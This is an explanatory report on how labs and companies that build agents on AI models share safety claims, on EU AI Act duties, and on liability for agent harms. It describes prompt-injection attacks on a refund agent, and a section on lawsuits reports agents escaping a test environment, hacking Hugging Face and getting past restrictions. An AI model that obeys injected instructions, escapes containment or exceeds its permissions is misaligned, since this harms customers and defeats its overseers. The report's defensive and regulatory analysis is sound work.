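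The trial is limited because the team had no real evidence about its new controls and did not carry out the final analysis of residual risk. One team member had also led the review of DeepMind's case, so the two papers are not independent. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but they could not establish whether it had played any role in the release of Gemini 2.5 or was only research. DeepMind had not written the argument for customers, but RobotCorp had nothing better to use.

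The workload is also a problem. The review took six people about a day a week for three months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a customer that started such a review on release day would have finished after the next version came out.

Barrett and colleagues want labs to supply three things with a model:

- safety application conditions, which state the assumptions behind the lab's claim and what the assembler must do to keep them true
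- an analysis of how the model fails and how attackers can exploit it, with reliability figures, so that assemblers don't have to discover the hazards for themselves
- capability results that an assembler can use to judge how capable an adversary its controls must withstand, tied to an identified configuration so that the assembler knows when they expire

A travel company has little use for the capability results, because its main adversary is a human fraudster. The failure analysis would help it most. If the lab reported that the model often accepts forged "approved by management" notes, the company could block that attack before launch.

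### Sample conditions of use for the refund agent

Suppose the lab tested its model in a refund set-up and claims that fewer than one in a thousand emails with hidden instructions lead it to attempt a forbidden payment or open a forbidden file. The lab could attach these conditions, which are as fictional as the claim:

1. The claim holds for the named model version and the named fallback model. The lab gives 30 days' notice before it changes either, and after a change the agent cannot make payments until the company has repeated its tests.
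2. The payment service enforces the €500 limit and a daily total, whatever the model requests.
3. The booking system lets the agent open only the file of the customer whose request it is handling.
4. Every email and attachment passes through the lab's injection filter before the model reads it.
5. The company does not fine-tune the model. Requests in a language that the lab has not tested go to staff.

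The condition on versions follows RobotCorp's rule, and it is justified because an update could change how the refund agent treats an instruction to ask staff before it pays more than €500. In its guide to Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists approvals among the areas where the model behaves differently from earlier models.

The payment limit and the restriction on files reduce the damage a successful attack can do, but they don't make the model harder to fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach and illustrates it with a human support worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker and some lies will succeed, so software limits the refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises companies to give an agent the same controls that a human in the same job would have. It also warns that filters usually miss well-developed attacks,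 so the company should not rely much on the filter in the fourth condition.

The language condition would be the most awkward for the travel company. If the lab had tested its injection claim only in the seven languages used in Anthropic's refusal test, the company would have to pass its German, Spanish and Italian emails to staff or persuade the lab to test more languages.

Labs already advise companies that build on their models. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that hidden text might trick an agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. Unlike such advice, a condition of use is tied to a particular evaluation result, so a company that breaks the condition knows which of the lab's figures it can no longer cite.

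A lab could also abuse the format, for example by requiring a person to approve every action, which would make almost any safety claim true but the agent pointless. A condition is fair if the assembler can check it and meet it at a reasonable cost, and if the lab met it in its own test.

### Objections to telling customers more

As Gardhouse and colleagues rightly point out, labs sell the same model to companies in thousands of trades and cannot foresee what each will build. Chip makers have the same problem, which is why the car industry's method exists. The lab has to describe only the uses it tested. Barrett, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) propose in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that each organisation take on the risk work where it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. For example, the lab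 knows how its model fails, and the travel company knows its fare rules. The lab could begin with a few common types of agent, such as customer service with payments, and one document would serve every customer building the same type. An assembler with an unusual design would still get little from these documents.

The worry that disclosure helps attackers is partly justified. A list of tested languages shows a fraudster which ones to avoid, and sharing it only with customers would not help much, since a fraudster can often open an account too. But a fraudster can easily try several languages without the list, while the company needs to know which languages are risky before it can send those conversations to staff. Labs already publish success rates for attacks, and neither the rates nor the test conditions contain the text of an attack. The Berkeley team would let labs keep details of vulnerabilities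 out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. The company would then have to trust the auditor's summary, which is worse than seeing the details but better than having no information.

A lab's legal objection to sharing failure rates is that they could reveal trade secrets, which both Article 53 and the code protect, but a failure rate reveals little about how a lab trained its model. The number of parameters probably reveals more, and it is on the EU's minimum list even though the travel company has no use for it. To keep that number secret, a lab using the code's form gives the total to the AI Office and only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, to customers. A lab that did not want to publish exact failure rates could give customers a range for those too.

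## Which legal duties fall on the company that assembles the agent?

The travel company has duties to regulators regardless of what the lab tells it. Under the EU's AI Act, these depend on the company's role and the agent's purpose. A refund agent brings a few light duties, while an agent that screens job applicants brings a long list, most of which falls on the company that built it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the duties on that list to December 2027 or later. It also strengthened what assemblers can ask of their suppliers.

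### One company in two roles

Under the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company can become a provider without selling anything. The travel company is the provider of the refund agent because it built the agent and runs it under its own name. It is also the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority.

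The lab is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and the Act sets separate rules for models and systems. The lab must document its model but does not have to check the refund agent.

Supervision is divided in a similar way. The AI Office supervises models and, with some exceptions, systems built on a model by the company or corporate group that made it. It would normally oversee Claude Code, because Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, while a national authority would oversee the refund agent. If a harm arose from the way the model and the travel company's configuration interact, each authority would be directly responsible for only part of the problem.

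### Which agents count as high-risk

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software.

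Travel refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The classification depends on the agent's purpose and hardly at all on its permissions. If the travel company raised the payment limit from €500 to €50,000, the agent could do a hundred times as much damage with each payment and would still not be high-risk. That makes sense for a law that aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but a company cannot use the Act's categories to judge how much it could lose.

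### Article 25, paragraph by paragraph

Article 25 sets out when a company takes over a provider's duties for a system someone else supplied, and what the suppliers then owe that company. The European Commission's *Article 25* page has the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

The first of the three situations in paragraph 1 is rebranding. A company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes that system's provider. The Austrian regulator RTR calls such a company a "quasi-manufacturer" and reads the rule as applying whatever the contract says. The Act's wording, "without prejudice to" contracts that allocate the obligations differently, is less clear. A contract can probably settle which company does the work and bears the cost, but the company whose name is on the product can still expect the regulator to contact it.

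A company also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The original provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment. A later change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then also uses it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Those changes are likely to be substantial.

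The last situation is a change of purpose, in which a company puts a system that is not high-risk, possibly a general-purpose one, to a high-risk use. In Schnurr's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it that ranks CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of this use, even though it changes nothing inside the chat system.

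All of these situations begin with an existing AI system. A company that buys access only to a model and builds the first system around it is a provider under the ordinary definition, even without Article 25. It has the same duties but may have a weaker claim on the lab, because Article 25(2) refers to the earlier provider of a system and does not mention models.

Under paragraph 2, that earlier provider stops being the provider of the system in question but must cooperate closely with the new one. Since July, the Act has spelled out what this includes where relevant:

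- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The earlier provider has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms of service might be enough. The Commission has taken a stricter line on classification. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider cannot keep its own system out of the high-risk category by excluding such uses in its terms while its marketing promotes them. It would be odd if the same sentence could end the duty to cooperate when it cannot keep a system out of that category, but nothing in paragraph 2 rules that out.

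Under paragraph 3, the manufacturer of certain regulated products counts as the provider of any high-risk safety component that it sells or puts into service under its own name. The paragraph does not apply to refunds.

Paragraph 4 matters most to a company that builds directly on a model. The provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies something for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the supplies that the paragraph names, so it now expressly covers a lab that supplies only a model. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt, except where they supply general-purpose models. The developer of an open general-purpose model may therefore need a written agreement with a company that uses the model to screen applicants, even if the developer owes its customers no documentation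 under Article 53. The Act does not explain how the developer would make such an agreement with a company that simply downloaded the weights. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services, components or processes, which would help small assemblers most because they have little power to negotiate their own.

Paragraph 5 preserves trade secrets and intellectual property, but it mentions only paragraphs 2 and 3. A lab that wants to keep something confidential under paragraph 4 will have to write that into the agreement.

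The July law also made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Large companies face the higher of the two figures. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower, as do somewhat larger "small mid-caps" since July. If the travel company were in one of these smaller categories and had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would be €3 million. A lab with a turnover of €10 billion would face up to €300 million. Because paragraph 4 binds both sides, an authority could fine a lab that refused to sign an agreement or an assembler that never asked for one.

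### What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 16 lists the provider's duties, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces it from the official text. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The table compares the main duties of both, including some that other articles set out in detail.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
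| Before launch | Meets the technical requirements, completes a conformity assessment, adds the CE marking and registers the system | If an employer using the system at work, informs workers' representatives and affected workers |
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
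| Data | Checks the quality of the data used for training and testing | Ensures that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| When something goes wrong | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Tells the provider and the authority, and suspends use if the system presents a risk |
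| People affected | Gives deployers the information they need | Tells people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them |

The provider's duties cover the whole system, including parts it bought. A company that builds a screening tool must show that the tool is accurate and robust, even though the company cannot look inside the model that produces the rankings. The company can ask the lab for help under paragraph 4, but the lab does not take over the duty.

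A company that is both provider and deployer has every duty in the table but loses the safeguard of having a separate company read its instructions and report problems. If the travel company sold its screening tool to a hotel chain, the hotel chain's staff would do both. When the travel company uses the tool itself, it follows its own instructions and reports incidents to itself, so the authority is the only outsider it must tell about them.

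### The postponed dates

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the July law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The deployer's duties follow the same timetable (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

Article 25 is also postponed. A company that builds a screening tool today must negotiate for information that it will have a legal right to request in a year. It has good reason to ask now, because it will need the information for a conformity assessment before the deadline, and a lab may take months to answer.

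The Act also lets a provider keep supplying an older system without meeting the new requirements if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the deadline. This exemption ends when the design changes significantly. The rule suits a machine that a factory produces unchanged for years, but a lab may replace the model behind an agent within weeks, and the Act does not settle whether a new model counts as a significant design change. An assembler that wanted to keep its exemption would therefore have a reason to stay on an old model, even if the new one resisted attacks better.

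### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model

An assembler that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of the modified model as well as of the system. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, a company meets this test if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

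Suppose the travel company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 5,000 refund emails of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). Going through the emails three times makes 15 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁷), or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The higher threshold, a third of 10²⁵, is about 74,000 times that amount. Even under the lower threshold for ordinary models, the company could repeat this training about 700 times before it became a model provider.

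A company that crossed the compute threshold would ordinarily have to document only its own modification. Very few assemblers will reach the threshold, which spares small companies duties they could not meet. But compute is a poor measure of lost safety, since even a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If the agent is not high-risk, the Act does not require the travel company to repeat the lab's tests, and the lab has no duty to test a variant that its customer made.

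The test is stricter for high-risk systems, where even a small amount of fine-tuning may count as a substantial modification if it affects compliance. A company could therefore need a new conformity assessment for its screening tool even if its fine-tuning is far below the threshold for models.

### What remains unclear

In a notice that EOC reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised several sets of guidelines during 2026, including one on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification. Neither of these seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission did issue its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and it published guidelines on transparency in July, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones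 de transparencia para los proveedores*. Assemblers thus have some help in deciding whether a system is high-risk but little in deciding who becomes responsible after a change.

Schnurr's paper is the most useful guide to the gaps. CERRE's members include companies with an interest in light regulation, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series, though the views are Schnurr's own. Schnurr wrote before the July law was final, but most of the questions remain open.

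A company might give all its employees a general-purpose assistant, which staff in the personnel department then use to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. They still rank the candidates themselves, and nobody decided to deploy a recruiting system, but the assistant now influences who gets an interview. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. A low threshold for counting as a provider would include many ordinary employers, but with a high one, a company could avoid the rules by never writing down what its staff use the assistant for.

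The test in Article 25 is whether somebody changed the system's intended purpose, which is harder to apply to agents. If a manager asks an agent with access to the company's email to prepare for Monday's interviews, the agent might decide to rank the applicants even though nobody changed its intended purpose. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Until the Commission says otherwise, the safest course is to block an agent's access to applicants' files unless the company is prepared to treat the agent as a high-risk system.

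Updates raise a similar difficulty. In one of Schnurr's variants, the vendor of a recruiting tool replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes markedly. Whether the change counts as substantial depends largely on whether the provider planned for it in the original assessment, so providers have an incentive to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr suggests that authorities might also check periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, which seems sensible for a product that changes several times a year.

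An AI system can start to perform differently because another system it depends on has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, uses those scores to set its alarms on the ward. If the first vendor improves its scores for elderly patients, the second system receives inputs unlike those it was tested on and may work less well, although its own vendor has changed nothing. The refund agent would have the same problem if it relied on a supplier's fraud score. The Act provides no obvious way to determine which company made the modification.

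The last gap concerns the lab's own duties. A provider that rules out high-risk uses escapes the duty to cooperate under paragraph 2, but paragraph 4 has no such exception. Schnurr asked in June whether a supplier could be free of one duty and still bound by the other. The July law did not settle the question, but it added fines for breaching either duty. On the plain wording, paragraph 4 still applies, so a lab whose terms forbid recruitment tools might have to assist a customer that builds one anyway. A lab would no doubt reply that it can close the customer's account. Nor does the Act appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the lab may not know that its cooperation is needed.

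### The United States

The main AI safety statutes in the United States apply to the labs that develop frontier models, not to the companies that build agents on them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

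These laws apply to companies that train the most powerful models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations, and its fuller duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. A bank with ten times that revenue would not be covered if it only bought access to a model and built an agent on it. The bank would also learn little from the frameworks that labs must publish, because they deal with catastrophic risks.

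Colorado's SB 26-189 is closer to the European approach. It covers automated tools that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring, and places duties on both the companies that develop these tools and the companies that use them. If the travel company recruited staff in Colorado, the law could cover its screening tool, though probably not its refund agent.

Older consumer law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a false statement about refund rights can deceive a customer whether a person or an agent wrote it. The travel company would be the natural target because it deals with the customer.

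### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators apply the laws they already have. On 30 October, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement through their cooperation forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of consumers. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, particularly to the firms that offer them to consumers. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the regulators complained that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open".

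The statement does not cover the refund agent, which works for a company, but the refund agent may soon deal with the kind of agent it does cover, when travellers have their own assistants write in for refunds. The data protection regulator has also spoken about agents more generally. In October it made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that had got past their restrictions during testing. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes the regulator's technology director as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator has not found any of these companies in breach, and it admits that current ways of training large models are hard to reconcile with UK data protection law. It has asked for evidence on agents to help it write guidance and a statutory code. So a British company that assembles an agent knows that it is responsible for the agent but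 has few details of what the regulator will expect.

Singapore's guidance is more detailed, but voluntary. IMDA's framework for agentic AI advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, name the people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and train the people who use it. Organisations still remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Much of this advice would suit the travel company better than the EU's rules for high-risk systems, because it applies to any agent that can cause damage, including one that only handles refunds.

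### Three versions of the travel company's agent

| Version | Travel company's role under the AI Act | High-risk? | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, used in-house | Provider and deployer | No | Transparency and staff training, already in force |
| Refund agent, sold to a hotel chain | Provider; the hotel chain is the deployer | No | The same, with the transparency duties divided between them |
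| Agent that screens the company's job applicants | Provider and deployer | Yes | Articles 16 and 26, from 2 December 2027 |

For the refund agent as built, the most visible duty is to make sure travellers know they are dealing with an AI system. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Providers with systems already on the market by that date had until 2 December to add the marks. The company must also take measures to help its employees understand AI, although the July law made clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Data protection law applies in full, and it is probably the stricter regime for an agent that can open customer files.

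None of these duties requires the company to test whether the agent grants the right refunds. Under the AI Act, the company could lawfully launch the agent without testing it for prompt injection. A data protection authority might well object because personal data is at risk, but usually after a leak.

The agent would still not be high-risk if the travel company sold it to a hotel chain. The chain could put its own name on the agent without becoming a provider under Article 25, because the rebranding rule covers only high-risk systems. But if the chain commissioned its own agent and ran it under its own name, the chain would be a provider under the ordinary definition, even if the travel company wrote all the code.

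The sale also makes the travel company a supplier, as the lab was to it. If the hotel chain began using the agent to sort job applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, and from December 2027 it could ask the travel company for documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The travel company can avoid the duty to provide these by stating clearly, before the sale, that nobody may turn the agent into a high-risk system. The same clause in the lab's contract would put the travel company at a disadvantage.

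The screening version is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. The provider must decide whether the exception applies and document its reasoning, and the authority may disagree. The travel company should not count on this exception, because it excludes systems that profile people, and software that ranks applicants by their likely performance almost certainly profiles them.

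For a recruitment tool, the company generally carries out the conformity assessment itself. It will have to certify that the whole system is accurate and robust, using its own tests and whatever the lab has agreed in writing to provide. If the lab provides too little, the company can complain to the authority, but complaining does not make it lawful to launch the tool.

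## Who can be made to pay when the agent causes harm?

Fines under the AI Act go to the state, so anyone who loses money or files because of an agent needs a separate civil claim to be compensated. The main routes are contract, negligence, a company's responsibility for its representatives, and product liability. Most claims would be against the company that deployed the agent. It is harder to hold the lab liable, and the clearest way to do so is through the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software.

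### Contract

A customer who sues for breach of contract has to prove what the company promised, that it failed to deliver, and what the failure cost. The customer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or explain how the agent went wrong. If the fare rules entitle a traveller to €300 and the refund agent pays €100, the travel company owes another €200, whether the mistake came from the model, the instructions or the booking database.

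A contract claim is the easiest route for most refund disputes, but it can be made only against the company that made the promise. If the travel company licensed its agent to a hotel chain and the agent refunded a guest too little, the guest could claim from the hotel chain but would have no contract with the travel company or the lab.

Contracts further up the chain do not weaken the customer's claim. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that agreements between businesses and their vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The lab's terms may disclaim all errors, but the traveller never agreed to them. The travel company's own terms, which the traveller accepted, may limit what the company owes. Consumer law restricts such limits, but business customers have less protection.

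It is less clear whether the company is bound when the agent promises something the company never intended, such as a refund on a non-refundable fare. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares this to a human agent signing a contract in the company's name, which would bind the company. The best-known case about a mistaken chatbot was decided on negligence instead and did not address that question.

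### Negligence and Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The claimant doesn't need a contract with the defendant, so they can sue any company in the chain, but they have to prove the case against each one separately. For example, the deployer might have ignored complaints about wrong answers, the assembler might have given the agent permissions it didn't need, or the lab might have known of a serious weakness and not warned its customers. The case against the lab is the hardest to prove because the lab holds most of the evidence. If the lab published the weakness in its system card, it can also argue that it warned its customers.

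Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury or property damage. An important exception covers careless statements to someone who reasonably relies on them, and Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada fell under it.

Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt took the trip and applied well within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

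In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Moffatt had proved all five things the claim required: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

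Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Schneier and others attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase of an argument the airline never explained.

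Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors reduced the damages by $20.

The ruling carries little weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so a better-prepared company might have won on that point. The tribunal also did not consider who built the chatbot, so the ruling only helps a claimant who sues the deployer.

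The standard of reasonable care will probably become stricter. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that seems reasonable now may look negligent once the industry has settled standards. A travel company that launches an agent today without testing it for prompt injection might persuade a court that few companies of its size ran such tests, but that argument will get weaker every year.

### Responsibility for one's representatives

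An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong and that it was connected with the job. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing their staff with software.

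That is a good reason to hold deployers liable, but the comparison with employees is not exact. Software owes nobody a duty and cannot commit a legal wrong, so a court cannot ask whether it took reasonable care, as it could with a clerk. The tribunal in Moffatt's case avoided this difficulty by treating the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement.

A German court took a similar approach in June 2026. According to Schneier, the court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google could not escape liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves or know not to trust AI blindly. The travel company may therefore get little protection from a warning under the refund agent's chat window that AI makes mistakes.

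Schneier leaves open whether the ruling will hold. The ruling also gives little guidance on dividing liability between companies, because Google made the model, built the summaries and runs the search engine. A court in Ontario may have to consider a similar question, because the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google there over a summary that falsely called MacIsaac a sex offender.

A supplier can also be liable as a customer's legal agent, meaning someone who acts on the customer's behalf. US laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers and, in general, to their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants argue that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, is such an agent. A federal court in California allowed that claim to go ahead in July 2024 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The court has not found Workday liable,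 and the applicants still have to prove that Workday acted for the employers and that its software discriminated unlawfully.

The current dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Rita Lin to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request for further nationwide classes, which could cover millions of people (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A hearing on the age claims is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The judge has also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

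Workday's arguments would also be useful to other companies that supply agents. It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. If the judge agrees that these differences rule out a group action, each applicant will have to sue alone. Few people will do that over one rejected application, so varied configurations, which make a lab's tests hard to apply to deployed agents, could also protect suppliers from claims.

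Applicants who want to stay in the age-discrimination group must also show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. A rejected applicant usually cannot see which features an employer had turned on.

Workday's role in this case is closest to an assembler's. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". A lab that only supplied the model inside a screening tool could make the same argument more convincingly, because it would be a step further from the employer's decision.

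### When the lab runs the agents itself

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

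California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. According to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, impose penalties, and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, which would need to bring its own claim. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified.

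The case will do little to clarify a lab's liability for its customers' agents, because OpenAI trained the models, set up the agents and ran them itself. The state also alleges that, during its experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it applies to its public models. The travel company uses a released model that it configured itself, so the lab could argue that the company's choices caused the harm, but OpenAI could not blame a customer for the Hugging Face attack. If the case goes to trial, though, evidence of what OpenAI knew about its models' behaviour may become public, which could help later claimants.

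Florida's legal theories are closer to those an injured person would use. Its suit of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI includes claims of negligence and strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is asking for damages and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. ChatGPT is again the lab's own product, so neither suit would settle whether a lab must pay when another company builds an agent on its model and that agent harms a stranger.

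### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to the lab, the assembler and the deployer (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025).

The law bars an argument that no defendant had yet used successfully, as far as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) could find. The paper gave Air Canada as an example of a defendant that had tried. The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which evidence and defences remain available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

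A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. It can also raise other defences, such as that the claimant sued too late. If the refund agent deleted a Californian customer's files, the lab could argue that the travel company should never have let the agent delete anything. The travel company could reply that the model failed to follow a clear instruction not to delete files. AB 316 allows both arguments, and a court might divide the fault between the two companies.

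A company may no longer argue that the agent acted alone, but it could make much the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Blycha and colleagues convincingly reply that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. Published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and taking actions that nobody can undo, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in stressing the danger because they are promoting their own system for registering and controlling agents, but the legal principle is well established.

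AB 316 does not make the claimant's case easier to prove. A traveller who sues the lab in California for negligence still has to show what the lab did wrong, usually without access to its records.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does more for claimants. It imposes liability without fault, so even a careful manufacturer has to pay if a defect in its product causes harm. Software counts as a product whether customers run it on their own devices or use it over the internet, and a developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer.

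The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the new rules cover products that a company first supplies or puts to use in the EU after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the rules into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A claimant sues under that national law, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a claimant there will be in a weaker position.

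Each country also decides whether to compensate non-material losses, such as distress over lost photographs, and whether to restrict the defence that science could not yet have discovered the defect.

A refund agent that the travel company launched in October stays under the old 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. That can change if the company substantially modifies the agent, because the modified agent then counts as a new product, even if the change came through a software update. The main test is whether the change was unforeseen in the original risk assessment, alters the agent's performance, purpose or type, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. New permission to delete customer files might well meet this test.

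The travel company is a manufacturer even if it never sells the agent, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. It is also liable for defects in components it integrated, so it may have to pay for a fault in a model it cannot inspect.

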